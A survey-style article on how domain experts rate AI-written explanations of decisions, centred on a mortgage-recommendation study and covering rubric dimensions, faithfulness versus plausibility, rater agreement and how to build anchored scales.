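# Expert rating of AI explanations: rubrics, raters, agreement and bias

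## What is rated, who rates it, and a mortgage study as the example

Expert rating of AI explanations is a method for judging how well an AI model explains its decisions. The model decides a case, such as whether a bank should approve a mortgage, and writes a few sentences explaining why. People who do that job for a living score the explanation, often from 1 to 5. Developers mostly use the method to compare a tuned model with a baseline model. The tuned model has had extra training to decide or explain better in one domain. The baseline is the same model before that training, or sometimes a different model. If loan officers give the tuned model higher scores, its developers report that it explains better.

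Raters follow a rubric, the written instructions for scoring. It defines each dimension, or quality to be scored separately, and gives a scale for it. The dimensions vary a lot between fields. In *Hierarchical Causal Abduction* (2026), four control engineers, a mathematician and two psychologists scored explanations of what an automatic control system was doing in a greenhouse, a building and a third setting. They rated clarity, accuracy, trust and usefulness, and the averages ran from 3.08 to 3.43 out of 5. In *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), industrial maintenance experts scored 27 model-written rationales on a scale from 0 to 10, mostly favourably.

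### Written reasons and numerical attributions

An explanation, in the sense used here, is text. The older and still standard way to explain a credit model is a numerical feature attribution, which gives each input a number for how far it pushed the decision one way or the other. Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools*, set out the two usual versions. In logistic regression, a simple statistical model, the probability p that a borrower defaults follows from

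log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₘxₘ

where the x's are facts about the loan and the β's are weights that the model learned from past loans. The contribution of fact j to this borrower's result is just βⱼxⱼ, and the contributions plus the constant β₀ add up exactly to the right-hand side. More complicated models have no such weights to read off. For those, lenders often use SHAP, a method from game theory that splits the model's output into a starting value and one signed contribution per input.

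Such numbers come from the model's own arithmetic, but they are hard for non-modellers to read. A written rationale reads like a loan officer's note, and it can tie several facts together and leave out those that did not matter. But it has no built-in connection to the arithmetic. Geng and colleagues tested how weak that connection can be, using 500 consumer loans, two conventional credit models, and three commercial language models that are now dated. When the prompt included the ranking of important factors, the language models copied it with one error in 3,000 outputs. When the prompt gave only the loan's details and the predicted risk, and asked for the four factors that mattered most, the answers matched between 6% and 23% of the real top four on average. Picking four of the 24 factors at random would match about 17%. Adding two worked examples to the prompt raised the range to between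 18% and 52%.

Those language models were explaining another model's decision, which is harder than explaining one's own. In the mortgage study below, a single model writes both the explanation and the decision. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes systems that predict and then explain, explain and then predict, or learn to do both together. The order affects how much we can expect from an explanation, because a model that explains second can justify whatever it has already decided, while one that explains first can at least draw on its explanation when it decides.

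### Why ask professionals

A US lender that turns down an application must disclose the principal reasons, according to the official interpretation of the rules by the CFPB, the federal consumer finance regulator. If the lender's model outputs only "deny", the lender has no reasons to disclose. *Wither AI* (Finkelstein, 2026), an article in the mortgage trade press, also reports that US laws and regulators still look for a person responsible for the decision, even though the federal licensing act for loan officers does not require an AI loan officer to have a licence.

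Cheng, Wang and Ghose (2026), in *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making*, describe the typical workflow. An AI system screens the application and recommends approval or denial, a loan officer reviews the recommendation and makes the final decision, and the applicant then receives the decision with reasons. The loan officer is therefore the first to read the explanation, and uses it to judge how closely to examine the file. This is one reason to ask loan officers, rather than the general public, to rate explanations. Another is that they know the job. It takes some experience to notice that an explanation discusses the neighbourhood at length but doesn't mention that the debt-to-income ratio is missing.

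Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a large database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI, of which 128, or 0.7%, had tested explanations on people. They found the 128 by keywords in titles and abstracts, so the true share is probably higher, but even ten times as many would be only 7%. Several of the 128 relied on two or three domain experts. Many had people answer only yes or no to whether an explanation was explainable, or compared the new method with a clearly worse baseline.

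Automated scoring is the cheaper alternative to expert rating. *ExCritique* (2026) interviewed nine practitioners, and all of them mentioned that automated judges and metrics are becoming popular. Participants had trouble interpreting the automatic scores, and they stressed that humans still need to check.

### Plausible or faithful

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the reasoning that produced the model's decision. An explanation can have either one without the other. The dangerous combination is an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful. In the paper's example, a judge reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing explanation, and mistakes the explanation for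 the model's real reasoning.

They argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who understood the model well enough to tell would not need the explanation. They conclude that human judgement measures plausibility.

This seems right for explanations that people read one at a time without access to the model, which is how nearly every expert rater works. The experts' scores can still be useful to a lender, because a loan officer can notice when an explanation misstates the applicant's income or cites a lending rule that doesn't exist. But an explanation can get every fact in the file right and list reasons that played no part in the decision. In *DiagnosticIQ*, maintenance experts mostly approved of the rationales of a model that failed to detect when the researchers reversed a rule's conditions.

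Sun adds a third quality, utility, which is whether the explanation helps a person do something, such as decide more accurately. Utility needs its own test because readers can like an explanation that does not improve their decisions.

### Three levels of evaluation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) provides the usual classification of the possible tests, based on the people and the task involved.

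In application-grounded evaluation, domain experts use the explanations while doing the real task or a shortened version of it. For example, doctors diagnose patients and the researcher counts the errors they catch. Doshi-Velez and Kim want the results compared with a demanding baseline, which is how much explanations written by humans would help with the same task. Human-grounded evaluation uses simpler tasks that lay people can do, so it is cheaper and allows bigger samples. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from the input and the explanation, or say what would have to change in the input to get a different output. Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no human subjects. The researcher computes a formal proxy for quality, such as how few factors a model uses. This is reasonable once a study with human subjects has shown that the proxy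 tracks what people find understandable.

Rating by professionals uses the experts that application-grounded evaluation calls for, but its task is closer to human-grounded evaluation. At the application-grounded level, Doshi-Velez and Kim judge an explanation by its effect on the end-task, such as better identification of errors. They allow partial tasks, and reading a file and judging the explanation is arguably a partial version of a loan officer's review, but a score from 1 to 5 records an opinion, not an effect on that review. They list choosing the better of two explanations as a human-grounded test. Researchers can therefore easily present an expert rating study as application-grounded when its results are human-grounded.

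### The mortgage study

Cheng, Wang and Ghose, of the University of Maryland and New York University, released their study in January 2026. They designed their method, LEXMA, to train a small language model to recommend mortgage decisions and explain them to loan officers and applicants, without paying people to write or score explanations for training. The baseline was Qwen3-4B, a small open model with 4 billion parameters.

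The files came from the public register that US lenders must fill in under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act. Cheng and colleagues used the 2024 records, kept only applications that the lender had approved or denied, and removed race, ethnicity and sex. They used a template to turn the remaining 41 facts about each application into a short prose description. In the study, a decision was "correct" if it matched the lender's, regardless of whether the borrower went on to repay.

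Training had three stages. First, GPT-5 supplied a decision and a short explanation for each of 30,000 files, with one chance to reflect and try again when its decision differed from the lender's, and the small model learned to reproduce the results. The second stage, on 15,000 files, was reinforcement learning, in which the model makes several attempts at each file and training strengthens the better ones. An attempt consists of hidden reasoning, then the explanation, then the decision. It earns a reward r of 1 if the decision matches the lender's and 0 if it does not, and training makes it more or less likely in proportion to

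A = r − r̄

where r̄ is the average reward over all attempts at the same file. Suppose six attempts out of eight match. The average is 0.75, so each of the six gets +0.25 and each of the two misses gets −0.75. Every word of an attempt shares in its credit or blame, including the words of the explanation, but the reward in this stage does not depend on the explanation's quality in any other way. The third stage, on 1,000 files, adjusted only the messages to applicants, with automatic rewards for plain language and polite phrases. The professionals saw the model as it stood after the second stage.

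Tuning brought the model's decisions much closer to the lender's. With the prompt for loan officers, the tuned model matched the lender on 84.5% of files not used in training, compared with 62.7% for the baseline and 63.9% for GPT-5. XGBoost, a conventional method built from many decision trees, reached 87.5%. Lenders had approved about 75% of the applications in the data, so if the test files had the same mix, approving every application would have matched the lender more often than the baseline did. More than a third of the baseline's explanations were for decisions the lender had not made.

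For the expert evaluation, Cheng and colleagues recruited three people working in mortgage origination, two with more than twenty years' experience and one with fourteen. Each reviewed ten applications, which makes thirty comparisons. For every application the expert read a summary of the file and two explanations, one from each model, without names and in random order. The expert first chose one of the two overall, and then scored both from 1 to 5 on three dimensions:

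- risk relevance, whether the rationale focuses on the factors that truly matter to the decision
- decision appropriateness, how well the rationale and the proposed decision fit the file
- explainability, how well the message conveys why the model reached its decision

The experts chose the tuned model's explanation in 24 of the 30 comparisons (80%). Its mean scores were higher on all three dimensions (p = 0.026, 0.005 and 0.006, in the order listed). Decision appropriateness rose most, from 2.2 to 3.9. Asked at the end to compare the AI explanations with their current way of working, two of the three experts found the explanations somewhat more useful and slightly easier to work with, and one saw no real difference.

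In one file that Cheng and colleagues print, a borrower in Ohio with an income of $42,000 a year wanted $205,000 to refinance a house worth $255,000. The file had no usable debt-to-income figure, and the lender denied the loan. The baseline model recommended approval and ignored the missing figure. The tuned model recommended denial, on the ground that the income could not support the loan without further verified resources. Cheng and colleagues suspect that the higher scores arose because training for correct decisions led the model to rely more on the evidence in the file. They support this hypothesis with their own reading of the outputs.

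For a second evaluation, Cheng and colleagues recruited 110 members of the public through Prolific, an online panel. Each participant looked at five applications and compared two versions of the message to each applicant. After excluding two people who had finished suspiciously fast, the researchers had 536 comparisons. Participants preferred the tuned model's message in 418 of these (78%). They also scored the messages on seven dimensions, and every difference was significant at p < 0.001.

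| Raters | Dimension | Baseline mean | Tuned mean | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan professionals | Risk relevance | 3.4 | 4.4 | 1.0 |
| Loan professionals | Decision appropriateness | 2.2 | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| Loan professionals | Explainability | 2.4 | 3.6 | 1.2 |
| Consumers | Clarity | 3.84 | 4.21 | 0.38 |
| Consumers | Politeness | 4.12 | 4.59 | 0.46 |
| Consumers | Fairness | 4.18 | 4.55 | 0.37 |
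| Consumers | Actionability | 3.44 | 4.05 | 0.61 |
| Consumers | Reasonableness | 3.76 | 4.22 | 0.45 |
| Consumers | Trustworthiness | 3.74 | 4.14 | 0.40 |
| Consumers | Satisfaction | 3.69 | 4.45 | 0.76 |

The professionals rated the baseline much more harshly than the public did and saw a larger improvement. But the two groups read different messages and scored different things, so the gains are not directly comparable.

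In the politeness row, people scored the fully tuned model's messages almost half a point higher than the baseline's. But Cheng and colleagues also ran an automatic count of polite phrases, a functionally-grounded measure, and it averaged 0.223 for both models. The count may miss kinds of courtesy that readers notice, or people who liked a message for other reasons may have rated it higher on politeness too.

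Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the public register leaves out detailed credit histories and past delinquencies, which a real underwriter would have. They also note that the expert results rest on three practitioners and thirty pairs, and the consumer results on an online panel. They describe the evaluations as clear directional evidence but no substitute for a large trial in live lending. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025), a review of 121 user studies, found samples ranging from 3 to 680 people, with a mean of 95. The expert group was therefore as small as the smallest sample in the review, though most of those studies did not need people with twenty years of mortgage experience.

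### Questions the study leaves open

Cheng and colleagues do not say whether the three professionals read the same ten files or thirty different ones, and they give no figure for how much the three agreed. Twenty-four choices out of thirty could be eight from each person, or ten, ten and four. It is also unclear whether the three meant the same thing by a 4, or whether three loan officers from other lenders would have scored the same way.

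It is also unclear what the experts were scoring. When the baseline recommended approving a loan that any underwriter would refuse, they might not have been able to rate the explainability of its explanation fairly. Their scores for risk relevance, decision appropriateness and explainability may be three separate judgements or one overall impression recorded three times. Their preference may also partly reflect length, tone or a style picked up from GPT-5, rather than the reasons given. With only three raters, it is unclear how reliable the one-point gain is.

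If the gain is real, did the tuned model's explanations give the actual reasons for its decisions, and would a loan officer who read them catch more of its mistakes?

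## What risk relevance, appropriateness and explainability mean

Cheng and colleagues define each of their three dimensions in one line. Each definition has at least two reasonable readings, and a rater's score can depend heavily on which one they choose.

### Risk relevance

Risk relevance means "whether the rationale focuses on truly decision-relevant factors". To score it, a loan officer notes which factors the explanation names, works out from the file which facts should decide the case, and compares the two. If the borrower's debts are the problem and the explanation is mostly about the age of the house, the score should be low.

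Omissions are harder to notice. An explanation can focus on a relevant factor and still omit a more important one. Covering all the main factors is a separate quality, completeness. Some studies score such qualities separately. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026), on explanations of court outcomes, has one score for whether a rationale is sufficient and another for whether it gives support. Omissions are quite likely in the mortgage study, because Cheng and colleagues wanted short explanations with only the critical factors. They also decided against a fixed list of factors to cover, since different loans depend on different facts. That seems right for the reader, but only someone who has studied the file can then catch an omission.

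An explanation can also name a relevant factor but get the direction of its effect wrong. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, built a credit-scoring system on 32,581 loan applications. For each prediction, they calculated which factors had raised or lowered the predicted risk, and had a small language model describe the four strongest in prose. In one case they audited, the language model described three of the four as raising the risk, although the calculation showed that they lowered it. A rater who checked only for relevance would have had no reason to mark the text down. This is one case, from a model with 2.7 billion parameters, and stronger models probably make the mistake less often.

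In lending, "relevant" has a further ambiguity. It can mean that a factor predicts lenders' decisions or that lenders may properly use it. The summary of the Ohio refinance leaves out the applicant's race but gives the minority share of the neighbourhood's population, and a model could learn that this share predicts denials. US fair-lending law forbids lenders to turn someone down because of the neighbours' race, so a loan officer who saw that share offered as a reason should give the lowest score.

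### Decision appropriateness

Here the definition is "fit between the rationale and the proposed decision for the file". Taken literally, this means raters judge whether the reasons support the decision. But Cheng and colleagues describe the tuned model's mean of 3.9 as "near agreement that the proposed decision fits the file", which is about whether the decision is right.

A loan officer needs little more than the explanation to check whether the reasons support the decision, but has to underwrite the loan to check whether the decision is right. The two results differ whenever an explanation supports a wrong decision well or a right decision badly.

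Judging what is "right" also requires a standard. The study's accuracy figures use the lender's decision as the standard, but the three professionals had only their own judgement, and an experienced underwriter will sometimes think the lender was wrong.

*MLlm-DR* (2025), a study of AI assessments of depression, goes further and combines the decision and the reasons in one score. Its clinical experts gave a rationale 3 points if they would have made the same assessment, 2 if it took a different perspective but reached a similar conclusion, and 1 if they found it unacceptable. The scale has no clear score for a careful rationale that reaches a different conclusion.

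### Explainability

Explainability is defined as "how well the message conveys why the decision was reached". Read literally, this includes faithfulness, which the loan professionals had no way to check. They could judge whether the text was easy to follow and whether it gave a reason specific to the borrower. In practice, then, the dimension probably measures clarity much more than faithfulness.

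An explanation can be readable but wrong about the actual grounds, like the rationale that Pratama and Tseng audited. *XAI-Arena* (2026) used a model grader, a language model that scores in place of a human, to rate explanations on eight dimensions, with almost 10,000 ratings for each. Clarity had the highest average, while transparency, which concerns how far the explanation reveals the model's logic, had one of the two lowest. The grader had no special insight into that logic, but its scores distinguished clarity from transparency.

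Asking experts directly about faithfulness may not help. In *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026), four medical specialists compared pairs of explanations for 50 patient episodes. Their agreement on which explanation was more faithful was −0.06, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement on the quality of the medical reasoning was also near chance (0.04), so the low agreement was not specific to faithfulness.

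The CFPB's official interpretation of US law requires that a lender's reasons for a denial "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". It does not require the lender to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A lender's explanations could therefore get excellent explainability scores because they are readable, and still give applicants inaccurate reasons.

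### Four explanations of one denied loan

An invented loan application illustrates the ambiguities. An applicant who earns $5,000 a month wants to borrow $240,000 to buy a $250,000 house. The mortgage would cost $2,000 a month, and the applicant already pays $750 a month on other debts, so debt payments would take 55% of income. The lender, whose limit is 50%, denies the loan. The applicant would have $48,000 in savings left after the purchase. Homes in the area are 50 years old on average.

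Four models write these explanations:

- **Old homes** (right decision, weak reasons): "Deny. Homes in this area are 50 years old on average, and the applicant wants the full 30 years to repay."
- **Savings** (wrong decision, good reasons): "Approve. Debts will take 55% of income and the down payment is only 4%, but savings would cover two years of mortgage payments."
- **Down payment** (relevant but incomplete): "Deny. The down payment is only 4%, so a small fall in house prices would leave the applicant owing more than the house is worth."
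- **Standards** (clear but generic): "Deny. The applicant does not meet our standards for a loan of this size."

Two loan officers, Dana and Luis, score them. Both think the lender was right to deny the loan. For risk relevance, Dana asks whether an underwriter would use the factors named, and Luis also takes off points for main factors left out. For decision appropriateness, Dana asks whether the decision is right, and Luis asks whether the stated reasons would justify it. For explainability, Dana asks whether the text is easy to follow, and Luis asks whether it identifies what in this file moved the model. Their scores might be:

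| Explanation | Risk relevance (Dana / Luis) | Decision appropriateness (Dana / Luis) | Explainability (Dana / Luis) | Mean (Dana / Luis) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old homes | 1 / 1 | 5 / 1 | 4 / 4 | 3.3 / 2.0 |
| Savings | 5 / 5 | 1 / 4 | 5 / 5 | 3.7 / 4.7 |
| Down payment | 5 / 2 | 5 / 2 | 5 / 4 | 5.0 / 2.7 |
| Standards | 2 / 1 | 5 / 2 | 5 / 1 | 4.0 / 1.3 |

Dana and Luis agree about everything in the file, but Dana ranks the savings explanation below the standards explanation, while Luis ranks the savings explanation first and the standards explanation last.

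Both raters give the old-homes explanation a 4 for explainability, even though its reasons are poor. That score makes sense if the age of nearby homes did affect the model's output, because the explanation then accurately describes a bad decision process, which the lender would want to know about. Another rater might give it a 1, reasoning that irrelevant facts explain nothing.

The savings explanation may be the most useful of the four to a loan officer, even though it accompanies the only wrong decision. It shows the 55%, so an officer who knows the limit can overrule the model in seconds.

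Luis rates the down-payment explanation lower because many US loan programmes accept 4% or less, so this reason would not normally justify a denial by itself. An applicant given only this reason might save for a bigger down payment, keep the other debts, and risk a second denial.

An explanation that cites only the lender's standards would fit any denial. Regulation B, the US rule on credit applications, requires a denial notice to give specific reasons, and it treats a reference to the lender's internal standards or policies as insufficient. A rubric can include a dimension for this fault. In *CARE* (2026), experts scored rationales about counselling sessions for informativeness, defined as giving "context-specific rather than generic statements". Informativeness had the lowest mean of the study's three dimensions, 4.20 out of 5.

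### A suicide-risk example

Real explanations from medicine have the same problems as the loan example, and some others. *Natural Language Explanations for Suicide Risk Classification Using Large Language Models* (Stern, Goh and colleagues, 2024) describes how four language models rated the risk in social media posts and explained their ratings. The models are now old, so their mistakes serve only as illustrations here. In one short post, the writer describes sadness, loneliness, trouble at school and some thoughts of suicide. Two models rated the risk as medium and cited those thoughts. WizardLM rated it as low, and its explanation was that the post contained no explicit mention of suicide or plan for it. The smaller Llama model also rated it as low, and cited a history of self-injury that the post doesn't mention.

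WizardLM's reasons fit its decision, because a low rating would make sense if the post had not mentioned suicide. A rater who reads decision appropriateness as Luis does could give it a 4, but one who goes back to the post should give it a 1. The Llama explanation could score well on risk relevance, because clinicians want to know about a history of self-injury. None of the three mortgage dimensions has an obvious place to record that this history is invented.

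The right decision is also less certain than in the loan example, where the lender had a limit. When five psychology PhD students rated the risk in posts, their agreement was 0.612 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. A psychology professor on the research team observed that neither the model nor the experts could tell "no risk" from "low risk". Honest raters would therefore differ on decision appropriateness even if they agreed on what the term meant.

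The professor also thought the models gave too little weight to previous suicide attempts and too much to self-injury without suicidal intent. How much weight evidence deserves seems especially hard to judge. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models for PTSD Severity Estimation* (2026), three trained graduate students checked 359 claims in model-written rationales. Their agreement (alpha) was 0.424 on whether the patient's words supported a claim and 0.575 on whether the model had drawn the correct inference. It was 0.038 on whether the model had over- or underestimated the severity, and the researchers dropped that question.

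### Other sets of dimensions

Researchers in other fields have divided quality differently. Yang, Ko and Woo (2026), in *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models*, reviewed 71 health studies in which people rated the output of language models, and grouped the studies' quality labels into six indicators. Most of this output was answers and advice, not explanations of a decision, so the indicators match the mortgage dimensions only roughly.

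| Indicator | What it covers | Studies (of 71) | Nearest mortgage dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Correct facts, agreement with guidelines, current knowledge, sound sources | 56 | None |
| Relevance | Answers the question, suits the context, gives usable guidance | 38 | Risk relevance, in part |
| Completeness | All essential points, in enough detail | 37 | None |
| Clarity | Easy to understand, well organised | 27 | Explainability, as Dana reads it |
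| Safety | Potential for harm or confusion, suitable warnings | 18 | None |
| Consistency | Stable when repeated, free of contradictions | 13 | Decision appropriateness, as Luis reads it |

Most of these studies used accuracy as an indicator, but the mortgage study has no equivalent. None of the six measures whether a text gives the model's actual reasons.

Yang and colleagues also found that the same label often covered different things. They had to classify "usefulness" as relevance, completeness or clarity, depending on how each study defined it. Five studies gave no definitions. If two models in different studies both score 4.2 for usefulness, a reader learns very little about how they compare.

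The meaning of "appropriateness" also varies between papers. Tam, Sivarajkumar and colleagues (2024) reviewed 142 studies in *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare* and sorted their criteria into 17 dimensions. They list appropriateness under relevance, which they define as addressing the user's query without unnecessary information. That definition has little to do with whether a loan decision is right. They also list omission under accuracy, whereas Yang and colleagues would have called it incompleteness. Even "faithfulness" has a different meaning in *CARE*, where it is how accurately a rationale reflects the counselling dialogue and the client's rating, not how accurately it reflects a model's internal workings. *Rubrik's Cube* (2025) collected more than twenty names for the qualities of a good explanation, including both faithfulness and persuasiveness,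 which a developer would not want to confuse.

Kyrimi, McLachlan and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI*, used a Delphi study to ask people what a good explanation in health AI needs. In a Delphi study, a panel answers several rounds of questionnaires, and the organisers revise the questions between rounds. The 39 participants were clinicians, AI developers and researchers who study explanation, and 32 of them took part in the second and final round. Participants rated the importance of each attribute from 1 to 7. Kyrimi and colleagues called an attribute critical if at least 80% rated it 5 or higher, and nine attributes met that threshold. These include being comprehensible (94%), being informative (94%), communicating uncertainty (91%) and being faithful to how the AI system turns inputs into outputs (84%).

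The panel's list has separate attributes for comprehensible and faithful, which the mortgage study combines under explainability. The list has no attribute for whether the decision is right. Transparency (72%), which the panel considered desirable but not essential, includes helping the user notice that the system is wrong, and by that standard the savings explanation is good.

The list is less helpful for deciding what to leave out of a rubric, because about two-thirds or more of the panel rated each of the 18 final attributes as important. It also lacks some relevant opinions, because none of the 17 regulators Kyrimi and colleagues invited replied, and they did not include patients.

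### Expert alignment

In *T-FIX*, Havaldar, You and colleagues (2026) propose a quality called expert alignment, which is whether an explanation relies on the criteria that an expert in the field would use. They distinguish it from plausibility and faithfulness. A model might correctly predict a dangerous infection and accurately explain how it did so, while using signs that few doctors would consider. Of the qualities here, expert alignment is the closest to risk relevance, and *T-FIX* gives a procedure for assessing it.

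Working with ten experts, Havaldar and colleagues wrote a list of criteria for each of seven tasks in medicine, psychology and cosmology. One criterion for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is that being over 65 raises the risk. A language model then splits each explanation into single claims, sets aside those that the input doesn't support or that don't help to explain the prediction, and groups the rest by criterion. Each group scores 1 if it fully captures its criterion, 0.5 if it does so partly, and 0 if not. A claim takes the best score of any group it belongs to, or 0 if it belongs to none. With n claims, the explanation's score is the average

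(a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ) / n

where aᵢ is the score of claim i.

Suppose the criteria for a mortgage were the debt ratio, the down payment and savings. An explanation that made one claim, about the small down payment, would score 1. Adding a good claim about the debt ratio would leave the score at 1, and adding a third about the age of nearby homes would reduce it to 0.67. So an explanation loses points for irrelevant claims but not for omitting a criterion, even the one that decided the case. Havaldar and colleagues' reason is that most high-quality explanations cite only three to five criteria. But an explanation that cites only a few still needs to cite the right ones for the case.

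The score doesn't depend on the decision being right. When Havaldar and colleagues compared alignment with accuracy across six models, most of the correlations were weak or statistically insignificant. They take this as a sign that today's models do not rely on expert reasoning. I am more cautious, because the score measures only the text, and a model may use expert criteria without writing them down. Either way, a high relevance score on a rubric does not replace checking the decision.

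### What the three dimensions leave out

The mortgage study's dimensions omit at least four qualities that other researchers score: factual accuracy, completeness, harm and uncertainty. Not every study needs all of them.

Factual accuracy is the hardest omission to justify, because language models sometimes invent facts. Cheng and colleagues write that a high-quality explanation must be factually grounded, but they didn't have the professionals score this separately. Checking an explanation's figures against the file takes little effort and doesn't require long experience in the mortgage business.

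Completeness matters most when the reader may act without reopening the file. Thoracic surgeons in *LLM Augmented Intervenable Multimodal Adaptor for Post-operative Complication Prediction* (2026) marked a model's remarks as worse than a surgeon's if they omitted critical risk factors or were too verbose. A sensible definition of a complete explanation is therefore one that includes every main reason and leaves out minor ones. In its interpretation, the CFPB similarly says that more than four reasons are unlikely to help an applicant. However, a rater can only judge completeness against the file. Without detailed credit histories in the files, the professionals could not have noticed that an explanation missed a string of late payments.

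Harm should be scored separately when some errors are much worse than others. Rating a person at risk of suicide as low risk is worse than the opposite error, but averaging accuracy and clarity scores would count both errors equally. In lending, the most serious error is probably an explanation that cites a ground the lender cannot legally use.

Uncertainty matters when people use an explanation to decide how closely to check a case, as loan officers do. A good explanation of the Ohio file would have shown how much less certain the decision was without the debt-to-income figure. The Delphi panel rated communicating uncertainty above faithfulness, but none of the six indicators from the health studies covers it. Raters can easily check whether an explanation states the model's confidence, but checking whether that confidence is justified requires many files with known outcomes.

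## Turning dimensions into a rubric with scales and anchors

From a one-line definition of risk relevance, a loan officer can learn what to look for, but not how a 3 differs from a 4. When Cheng and colleagues describe their scales, they define the dimensions but not the points. Anchors describe what each point means. In *Best Practices for Developing and Validating Scales*, Boateng, Neilands and colleagues (2018) break the development of a rating instrument into nine steps. For explanations of AI decisions, the work is roughly to list the ways an explanation can fail, turn them into items (the single questions that raters answer), choose scales and write anchors, try the draft on a few experts, revise it, and test the result.

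### From failures to items

Professionals usually find it easier to point out what is wrong with an explanation than to define a good one, so failures are a sensible place to start. A list for mortgage explanations might include these:

- It gives a figure that is not in the file.
- It treats a factor that lowers the risk as one that raises it.
- It leaves out the fact that should decide the case.
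- It dwells on facts that don't matter.
- Its reasons would fit any denial.
- Its reasons support the opposite decision.
- It cites a ground that the lender may not legally use.

The list should include failures that readers tend to miss. Pratama and Tseng warn that a fluent but ungrounded credit rationale can be more persuasive than the correct one.

Boateng and colleagues recommend drafting items from both existing literature and interviews or observation, and starting with at least twice as many as the final instrument will have. Bentheim, Fehring and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Physician Discharge Summaries*, started with 43 qualities that doctors want in the letter a hospital sends when a patient goes home. They dropped 12, mostly because these were administrative, mattered little to clinical decisions or were hard to judge from the letter alone. They merged the other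 31 into 12 items.

Experts' criteria can also be wrong. *Position* (2026) compared 1,135 scoring criteria from HealthBench Professional, a version of OpenAI's HealthBench test for medical AI, with clinical guidelines. The guidelines contradicted 28 of the criteria and did not address another 67. A language model did most of the comparing, so the counts are approximate. A lender could check its draft items against its own underwriting guidelines and Regulation B in the same way.

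Each item should cover one thing. Decision appropriateness covers two, the decision and the reasons. Raters also need the information to answer each item, which rules out asking loan officers whether an explanation gives the model's real reasons. *Impact of a Digital Scribe System on Clinical Documentation Time and Quality* removed two of the nine questions from an established instrument because the raters, students who had listened to a recording of the consultation, could not answer them.

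### How researchers developed PDSQI-9

PDSQI-9, an instrument for rating AI-written summaries of medical notes, is the best-documented example of the whole process. The summaries are written for a doctor about to see a patient who has already visited several other doctors. Although a summary doesn't explain a decision, it has similar faults, because the model must pick the relevant facts from a long file and report them correctly.

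*Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025) describes a "semi-Delphi" process, a looser version of the Delphi method, with three rounds and nine stakeholders. The stakeholders were three physicians who also worked in clinical informatics, two software developers, two data scientists, a computational linguist and a quality improvement specialist.

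In round one, the panel reviewed the literature and chose to start from PDQI-9, which doctors had long used to rate other doctors' notes. They then looked for faults typical of language models, such as invented facts and omissions. They removed two attributes, "up-to-date" and "consistent", because revised versions of other attributes covered them. They also added attributes for citations and stigmatizing language. In round two, they refined the definitions and wrote scoring instructions. In round three, three senior physicians from different specialties tried the instrument, and the panel revised it until all three agreed on the wording.

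| Attribute | What raters judge | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Cited | Whether statements have correct citations to the notes | 1–5 |
| Accurate | Whether the summary is free of false information | 1–5 |
| Thorough | Whether it omits anything important | 1–5 |
| Useful | Whether content and detail suit the intended reader | 1–5 |
| Organized | Whether order and grouping are logical | 1–5 |
| Comprehensible | Whether the language is clear and familiar | 1–5 |
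| Succinct | Whether it avoids redundancy | 1–5 |
| Synthesized | Whether it connects facts into a clinical picture | 1–5, or not applicable |
| Stigmatizing | Whether it blames or discredits the patient | Yes/no |

The anchors for thoroughness show how specific a scale can be. They distinguish a pertinent omission, which could change what the doctor does, from a potentially pertinent one, which would only be useful to know. A summary scores 5 with no omissions of either kind, 4 with some potentially pertinent omissions, 3 with only one pertinent omission, 2 with one pertinent and several potentially pertinent omissions, and 1 with more than one pertinent omission. Even this scale has a gap, because a summary with one omission of each kind fits neither 2 nor 3.

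The instructions also include a rule that a summary does not lose accuracy points for repeating a mistake in the doctor's note. Without this rule, raters would disagree about how to score such summaries. A mortgage rubric needs the same rule, since an explanation can only be as accurate as the file.

### A worked scale for mortgage files

Boateng and colleagues recommend a five-point scale for items that range from none of a quality to a lot of it. Scales with two or three points are less reliable, and having more than seven points adds little.

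The hard part of rating risk relevance is deciding which facts matter in a particular file. Two loan officers who will not be raters could decide this by writing a key for each file before anyone reads the explanations. The key would list up to four main factors, which should weigh most in the decision, and the minor factors, which an underwriter would note but not rely on. Anything else is irrelevant. A missing figure can be a main factor, as the debt-to-income ratio was in the Ohio refinance.

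For the invented loan from the previous section, the key would list one main factor, the debt ratio, which was over the lender's limit, and two minor factors, the small down payment and the savings. The rater then answers the question "Are the reasons in this explanation the ones that matter for this file?"

| Score | Anchor | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Every reason is a main factor | "Deny. Debts will take 55% of income." |
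| 4 | At least one main factor; all other reasons are minor factors | "Deny. Debts will take 55% of income, and the down payment is only 4%." |
| 3 | At least one main factor and at least one irrelevant reason | "Deny. Debts will take 55% of income, and homes nearby are 50 years old." |
| 2 | No main factor, but at least one minor factor | "Deny. The down payment is only 4%." |
| 1 | Only irrelevant reasons, or no reason specific to the file | "Deny. Homes nearby are 50 years old." |
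| Cannot judge | The file is too incomplete or contradictory to tell which facts matter | None |

Every explanation fits exactly one row. To keep this item separate from the others, raters do not take off points here for omitted main factors or wrong figures. A completeness item counts how many of the key's main factors the explanation names, and wrong figures belong under factual accuracy.

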